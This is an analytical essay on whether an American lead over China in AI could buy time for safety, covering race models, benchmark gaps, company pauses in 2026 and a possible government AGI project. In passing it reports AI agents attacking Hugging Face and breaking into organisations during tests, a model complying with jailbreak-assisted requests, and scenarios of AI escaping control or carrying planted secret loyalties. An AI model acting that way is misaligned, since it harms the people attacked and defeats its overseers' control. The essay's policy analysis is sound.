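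## How large the lead is and what it can buy

Small steps take time, and Aschenbrenner expects a lead over China to provide that time. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the leader could use part of the lead to pause for six months or to move computing power to alignment.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Effective compute now grows by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which gives a developer 12 months to check its system after each OOM. In a takeoff of five OOMs in a year, it would have only 2.4 months for each. If it was six months ahead and spread its whole lead evenly over the five OOMs, it would have another 1.2 months for each, or 3.6 in total. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how long a developer would need to become confident in a system after each OOM.

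A faster takeoff makes the same lead more decisive militarily, but leaves less time for each step. The table assumes growth of one OOM a year before takeoff, which is about today's pace, and five a year during it. At those rates, a rival following the same path six months later is half an OOM behind before takeoff and two and a half OOMs behind during it. The table shows how far behind the rival is when the leader's takeoff ends.

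| Lead at the start | Time to check each OOM if the leader spends the whole lead | Speed-up in alignment research needed to match 12 months at today's pace | Rival's distance behind if the leader spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months | 5 times | 0 |
| 2 months | 2.8 months | 4.3 times | 0.8 OOMs |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 times | 2.5 OOMs |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 2.5 times | 5 OOMs |
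| 24 months | 7.2 months | 1.7 times | 6 OOMs, with its own takeoff still a year away |

A developer could do more in these months than calendar time suggests, because AI systems would also speed up alignment research. With no lead, alignment research would have to go five times faster than today to put as much work into each OOM. A two-year lead cuts that to 1.7 times, which is much easier to believe. But some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Training a large model takes months, so an extra 1.2 months would allow more tests but might not be enough to fix a fault they uncovered. A leader could instead save all six months for the most worrying step, if it could identify that step.

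Pausing also uses up the lead, so a country that starts 12 months ahead and pauses for six is then only six months ahead. Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead for a military advantage and a strong bargaining position as well as for safety. Two years might be enough for all three, but six months is not, unless takeoff is so fast that a remaining lead of a few weeks would still be decisive.

Moving chips to alignment could use up less of the lead than pausing. If progress is proportional to computing power, giving up half the chips would double the length of a one-year takeoff and use up 12 months of lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress only ten times faster. On that assumption, halving the effort would slow progress by about 11 per cent and use up around six weeks. But he made the assumption about researchers, and he thinks chips for experiments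 are the tighter constraint, so the actual delay would probably be between these two estimates.

### Measuring the gap

The strategy depends on the gap between the leading American and Chinese projects when AI research becomes automated. Nobody can measure this gap in advance, so researchers compare released models. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

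In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months. An earlier analysis that ran to October 2025 had put the lag at three months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which it could plausibly have matched the world's best. A match counted as plausible if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of re-estimates from resampled benchmark results. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, about half the size of the step between models in a takeoff with five big training runs.

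The definition matters this much because companies release models every few months and progress between releases is invisible. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that one can measure the lag from the leading model scoring just below the follower, from the one scoring just above it, or from a smooth line through all the leading models. scaling01 prefers the line. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That put it above GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind by the first method and five by the second.

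Hacking ability matters more than most skills here because a cyberattack is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. It also warns that the result does not show whether open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

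The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tended to find larger gaps. In April it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspected a political agenda and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

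Then Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag.

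That was premature, at least for hacking. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while K3 was far behind and failed at the hardest levels. CAISI notes that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its other estimates because it comes from this one benchmark. By late September, the research company Artificial Analysis had scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its general index. SiliconANGLE reported a comparison by the Chinese company Xiaomi that put Kimi K3 at 44 and Xiaomi's own new model at 46.3.

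Most of these estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months, and the choice of test can move them by several months either way. They may understate the American lead. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. A six-month lag means the leader reached the follower's current level six months ago. Catching up could take more or less time than that, because it depends on the chips, people and AI assistance that each side will have from now on.

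### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (14 May 2026) sets out how the United States could extend its lead over China from "at least several months" to 12 to 24 months. It describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line, fought on four fronts: the most capable models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. Anthropic considers model capability the most important, but thinks China could win with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster.

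Anthropic's case rests on chips. It cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so Anthropic expects the advantage to compound as AI takes over more of the research. It attributes the small gap between existing American and Chinese models to chip smuggling and to Chinese companies using data centres outside China and copying American models.

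The paper sketches two versions of 2028. In the good one, Congress and the administration have closed these routes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, and China gets 2028's new capabilities in 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has deployed them more effectively in its economy and armed forces. By Epoch AI's measurements, the American lead in May 2026 was already close to the one in the bad version. Reaching a lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore require a large change within about two years.

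Anthropic wants tighter export controls and more money to enforce them, legal action against copying, and support for exports of American AI. It argues that a large lead would help safety because companies and governments in a close race would feel pressure to skip precautions, and because China would be more willing to discuss safety with a country that was well ahead. The second claim is doubtful, since a rival that fears being permanently behind may want to talk but may also turn to sabotage.

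The paper's evidence on Chinese safety practice is more solid. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support a preference for American leadership, but they concern misuse by customers and provide little evidence about which country would better align a superintelligence.

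Anthropic sells models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it proposes. The paper doesn't say how many of the 24 months a leading company should give up for safety. It says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, which is vaguer than Aschenbrenner's six-month delay. If a leading company used its whole 12-to-24-month lead to slow a one-year takeoff, it would have two to three times as long to check each OOM.

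### How a lead shrinks

A country can lose its lead most quickly if its model's weights are stolen, because the theft closes the whole gap at once. Aschenbrenner warns that a country that stole an automated AI researcher could use it to start its own takeoff and, if it were less cautious, reach superintelligence first. A leader therefore needs good security before it pauses. Otherwise, a six-month pause to make a system safe also gives foreign spies six more months to copy it.

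Stolen algorithms would do less damage, but they are harder to protect. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the main ingredients, such as a model's architecture and the rules for scaling it up, in a one-hour call. He thinks Chinese engineers have the practical know-how to use them, since they already train large models. In 2024 he expected American algorithms to become worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, which is a lead of one to two years at a tenfold gain per year. He also expected China to steal most of this advantage unless the laboratories tightened their security.

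Followers can learn a lot without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner's example is Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose architecture was nearly identical to that of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. A leader could stop publishing, but employees who change jobs would still take ideas with them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a large number of a stronger model's answers, lies somewhere between theft and ordinary imitation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares the laboratories from building their own training data. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at hacking than at other things. That would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate attacks, leaving little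 to copy.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model. During a takeoff, a leader could keep its best systems for internal use, and followers would have nothing recent to copy. The measured gap of four to eight months could then widen for a reason largely unrelated to research speed. The leader would have to give up the revenue from selling those systems, which is easier for a government project than for a company with investors.

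The sale of chips matters most over a period of years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and equates this with a lead of one to two years. That matches the growth rates in Situational Awareness. Tenfold is one OOM, which takes a year to gain if algorithms improve as well, or two years from additional chips alone. The same conversion gives rough values for the other cases that Alexander discusses:

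| American advantage in computing power | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|
| 31 times (chips added in 2026, if China could not smuggle any) | 18 to 36 months |
| 10 times (today's total, or chips added in 2026 with smuggling) | 12 to 24 months |
| 9.8 times (today's total, less the cost of safety rules) | 3 to 6 days less than with 10 times |
| 2 times (chips added in 2026, if Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China) | 4 to 7 months |

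These leads are longer than the measured ones. A tenfold advantage should put American models 12 to 24 months ahead, but most tests found a lead of four to eight months. Theft and distillation may explain part of the difference, as Anthropic believes. Another part is probably explained by how the chips are used. Several American companies divide them up and use many of them to serve customers, so no single training run has ten times the computing power of China's best.

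### What safety measures cost

Alexander argues mainly that safety rules use up very little of the lead. He looks at bills in California and New York and a proposed federal bill, which would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. He estimates that two nonprofits that run such tests have combined budgets of about $20 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same, about a thousandth of the cost of a very large training run. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

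A 2 per cent increase in training costs turns a tenfold advantage into one of 9.8, which shortens the lead by less than a week. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten it by many months, and Alexander is scathing about officials who oppose safety rules because of the race but support the sales. He also thinks some safety measures would lengthen the lead, because requiring companies to protect their model weights makes theft harder and devices that report a chip's location make smuggling harder.

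His estimate seems reasonable for tests and paperwork, even if it is too low by a factor of five, but it doesn't cover the measures Aschenbrenner has in mind. A six-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of the lead Alexander infers from chips, and most or all of the lead measured by benchmarks. The United States can follow current safety rules without losing much of its lead, but given the gap measured by benchmarks, it could not pause for six months in the middle of takeoff and expect to remain far ahead.

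### Would a leader spend its lead?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

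A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its lead determines how careful it is. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety than that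 without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety of 0.3, which still leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity allows twice as much safety for the same lead.

This supports the core of Aschenbrenner's claim. In the model, the leader uses its entire lead to improve safety, and a longer lead allows more improvement. But reducing enmity works just as well, and a strategy of winning decisively is likely to increase enmity.

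The model is also known for its results about the number of teams and what they know. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by gambling. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the range of capabilities counts for twice as much as the whole range of safety:

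| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk considerably, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners on safety. Knowing other teams' capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is close behind can see that cutting corners could win the race.

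The result about information depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously and watch each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an informal truce. This model seems closer to the real race, which lasts for years and gives each side many chances to react.

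Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms' behaviour depends on the risk of disaster, and that they only race when it is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's expectations of the other matter. Faster progress on safety favours restraint.

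The risk may have to be very high, though. Two equally advanced firms do better by holding back together only if the annual risk from racing is at least as large as the annual profit growth they would give up. If racing would make profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, the risk would have to be around 20 per cent a year. These firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they counted the harm to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes its contribution as separating this shared risk from the two other forces that drive racing, impatience and the contest for the prize.

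A pause also doesn't remove the danger from systems that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses above the safety threshold keeps running a risk until safety catches up. They call this "state risk", a term from a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner. To use its lead well, a leader would therefore have to pause before it built the system it was worried about.

The follower's behaviour may matter as much as the leader's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in its race game made more unsafe choices. In a simplified version of the game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable only if unsafe play has at least a 51.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Below that threshold, a player facing a safe opponent does better by playing unsafely.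 A long American lead might make the American project safer and the Chinese one more reckless, which would matter if China later caught up or stole the model.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it develops more dangerous models. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies the logic of the race-to-lead strategy to a single company, and it shows a weakness of that strategy, which is that the promise to be careful lapses when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a developer to take the greatest risks at that point.

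OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering most training and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

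These decisions are evidence that companies in a close race sometimes slow down. They came within weeks of Kimi K3, when the American lead looked smaller than it had for a long time. The companies seem to have responded more to visible failures than to the size of their lead, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict. But the pauses were short and covered only part of the work. Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month lead, and nobody has yet given up close to six months.

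On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety,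 according to ETV Bharat. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Evaluators had been promised, but by early October no agreement on the speed of development had been announced. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. The nearest competitors to the leading American models on that index are also American, so no company can use the country's lead over China to pause on its own. If one paused for six months, the United States might still be ahead of China, but the company would probably lose its place to a domestic rival within weeks.

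## What government control would add and cost

Aschenbrenner argues for a national project partly because it would have no domestic rivals. American laboratories may want to use some of their lead to work on safety, but they would have to do so together, and he doubts that competing start-ups would cooperate.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacks something critical on its own, and to have the project running by 2028. The leading laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the initial danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products again, much as Boeing used technology from its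 air force bombers in the 707 airliner. Dubach calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, though Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to take the companies over outright.

The government may already have the legal means for such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and control the distribution of the materials and facilities those contracts need. A president who used it to claim the best chips would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

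Aschenbrenner is not confident that the project would be competent. He expects the government to start late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his early research, and although the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the full-scale American effort didn't start until nine months later. The same delay would use up three-quarters of a one-year takeoff.

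### Pooled chips

A government would add more by combining what the AI companies already own than by spending more money. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year today, and Aschenbrenner thought total investment in AI could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027 anyway. If five companies with equal numbers of chips merged, the new project would have five times the computing power of each, a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At today's pace of one OOM of effective compute a year, that is worth about eight months of progress, which matches the upper end of most recent estimates of the American lead over China.

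In practice the gain would be smaller, because most of the chips are serving customers. Aschenbrenner mentions that Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but had only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters. To use the rest, a project would have to take them from paying users. The chips also differ in design and are in buildings far apart, and engineers would have to rewrite software that one company had built around its own machines.

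A merger might also slow the search for better algorithms. Competing companies try different approaches and copy whatever works, whereas a single project has to choose between them. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, list bureaucracy and limits on innovation among the drawbacks of centralising. They are unsure how centralising would affect the race with China, because a faster American project might widen the lead enough to reduce racing, or it might prompt China to speed up.

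### Protection against theft

A RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites lends some support to Aschenbrenner's doubt that a private company could keep its model weights from Chinese spies. The government could vet and monitor staff, provide offices built for secret work, share intelligence about who was trying to get in, and guard the data centres. A single project would also give thieves fewer ways in than several companies do.

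This protection might come too late. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI judges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories already, and that other powers probably have too. If so, some of the staff moved to a secret site would be spies. Gladstone AI also warns that data centres built with parts from existing supply chains could contain Chinese back doors. Companies in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so a project that began in 2027, with takeoff expected in 2028, would have to use whatever hardware it could buy.

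Strict security has failed before. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, had censors and armed guards, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A spy inside a merged project could also learn what all the companies knew, while a spy at one company today learns mostly that company's secrets.

The government could still make theft much harder, but it would not have to merge the companies to do so. If its agencies can secure one site, they can probably secure three, at greater expense. The threat of theft is therefore a strong reason for government involvement, but a much weaker reason for a single project.

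### Someone who can slow down

A single project would create fewer chances for a system to escape control. Suppose five companies each build a system with a 5 per cent chance of escaping. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 23 per cent. A single project would run the 5 per cent risk once, and could wait until it had reduced that risk. The companies use similar methods, so their failures would probably be correlated and the difference would be smaller.

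Leaders need to know about a problem before they can stop for it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, proposes that technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Regular intervals alone would not be enough in a fast takeoff, because at five orders of magnitude a year, effective compute would grow 18-fold between quarterly reports. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling, which at that pace would mean every 22 days. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, which would mean every six weeks, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase, which would mean every eight weeks.

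For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president ahead of all other messages. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage of development, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to forbid training a new model.

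These are sensible rules, but a project founded to win a race might not follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That could be hard, because by then they would have spent enormous sums and told the country that its survival depended on finishing first. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany did not have one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else kept working on the bomb.

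Congress could also solve the coordination problem without merging the companies, by authorising one agency to halt training at all of them. Aschenbrenner objects that regulators couldn't keep up with a fast takeoff, but the head of a national project would have to judge from the same ambiguous data. The head's advantage would be working with the researchers every day instead of relying for information on companies with an interest in continuing.

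### Allies and everyone else

Aschenbrenner would bring in other countries at two levels. The first is an inner alliance of democracies that would build superintelligence together. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and other allies their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. He hopes the allies would also act as a check on how the United States used its power.

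In 1946 Congress, which had not known about the agreement, barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. A country that gave its engineers and factories to an American project would want firmer guarantees than Britain had. In a series on international projects, Forethought discusses voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable. One of its models is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. Following that model would mean treating AGI as shared commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon.

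Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he expects the United States to enforce the rules if necessary. North Korea joined that treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Superintelligence would probably be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick and is harder for inspectors to track than plutonium.

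A country that could enforce a ban on all others building a technology would have some of the power of a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone having set one up. It would then matter a great deal who ran the project, to Americans as much as to foreigners.

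### Power at home

An advantage great enough to disarm a nuclear power would also work against the leading country's own citizens. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would make it possible to overthrow the American government. Whoever controlled it could hack elections, broadcasters and the armed forces, persuade generals, or design a biological weapon and pay somebody to make it.

He uses this as an argument against private companies, because a chief executive might stage a coup. He points out that the American military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders stop it. These checks have lasted for more than two centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He therefore considers trusting the companies more radical than setting up a government project.

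But the old system works because it needs many people who can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state. Suppose a coup needs 500 officers and each is 99 per cent likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 1 per cent. Real officers influence one another, and one refusal may not stop a coup. But 500 copies of the same AI model would very probably all give the same answer.

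Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a chief executive who wanted to seize power wouldn't need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He also expects superintelligent systems to eventually run the armed forces. A president or general could then seize power without soldiers' help, so his footnote weakens his case for trusting the government.

Successful alignment would make this danger worse. A system aligned to obey whoever is in command will obey an order to arrest the opposition. A leader planning a coup with unreliable AI would have to worry that it might expose the plot or fail at the critical moment. Better alignment would remove that worry, and by then automation might have replaced the people who could refuse orders. The race-to-lead strategy could therefore solve alignment, its hardest technical task, and still leave one person in command of a fully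 obedient army.

Developers could instead train the systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the head of the project. The systems would then provide part of the check on power that conscientious officers provide now. But a system that sometimes disobeys its commander is harder to correct when its judgement is wrong, so this protection against tyranny could increase the risk of losing control of the systems.

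Someone could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the person it secretly served gave an order. Forethought warns that such loyalties could be hard to detect. Alignment research would help, because methods for finding faults that researchers have planted in a model should also help find planted loyalties.

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad overall, according to Forethought's summary of their paper. They tentatively guess that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power, and would rather see people improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a merger. This seems about right, though the paper is a rough research note. If several companies have similar systems, the others may notice when one of them attempts a coup and be able to help resist it. A fast takeoff weakens this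 protection, because one company could pull far ahead within months, and its chief executive, unlike the leader of a democracy, would not have been elected.

### Safeguards and doubts about them

Aschenbrenner wants Congress to oversee the project and suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials. He notes that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a special division plan for theft, foreign attack and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Forethought's proposed safeguards include dividing decision-making authority, sharing access to AI capabilities, and setting rules for the legitimate use of AI in military, cyber and research work. With shared access, for instance, Congress and the courts could use AI systems as capable as the president's to check what the president's systems were doing.

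Some of these safeguards would undermine the reasons for having the project. Each institution that gets access to the best systems gives spies another place to steal them from. Each official who must consent makes it harder to decide as quickly as a fast takeoff would require. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether anyone was following the rules.

The defence-contractor model leaves companies with less power to object than one might expect. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and a discussion of it under *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law. She explains that, with limited exceptions, a contractor can't simply end a contract because the government has broken it. (Some types of agreement allow broader rights, and she did not know whether OpenAI had negotiated them.)

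A contract that permits only lawful uses may not help much either. *All Lawful Use*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that American agencies can legally buy data about citizens from companies and analyse it in bulk. The government also defines some terms very narrowly. A director of national intelligence once denied under oath that the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The agency used "collecting" to mean searching a database, not building one. Before AI, agencies lacked the staff to read most of what they could lawfully obtain, but a superintelligent system could read it. Legislators would have to forbid specific uses in advance, which is hard to do for abilities nobody has seen yet.

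### What Washington has done since 2025

The Genesis Mission was the first federal programme to invite comparison with the Manhattan Project. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, a year after the US-China Commission recommended a crash programme for AGI. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, which researchers would use to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order listed fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum computing and semiconductors, and called for a working demonstration on at least one problem within 270 days.

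The Genesis Mission has some of what Aschenbrenner's project would need, including secure government sites such as Los Alamos and staff with security clearances. But its purpose is to use AI for science, not to reach superintelligence before China. It did not merge the AI companies or put the government in charge of their most capable models, and an executive order cannot appropriate the trillions of dollars he expected from Congress.

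In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' hacking abilities. Such reviews could give officials early warning, but not the power to stop a training run. They would also miss dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July.

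On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the monitoring and reviews. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although its text states that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

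Aschenbrenner had predicted that the companies would agree to merge "more or less voluntarily", as they had made voluntary safety promises to the White House in 2023. The accord is much closer to those promises than to a merger. Each company keeps its own chips, secrets and final decisions, and the accord doesn't settle who is fit to do the auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece from 6 November about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a stake in the answer, but a company that can choose both its auditor and the test does have an obvious incentive to choose lenient ones.

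On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. In official usage the term now covers ordinary chatbots, so a government body with "super intelligence" in its name may have nothing to do with systems that far exceed human abilities.

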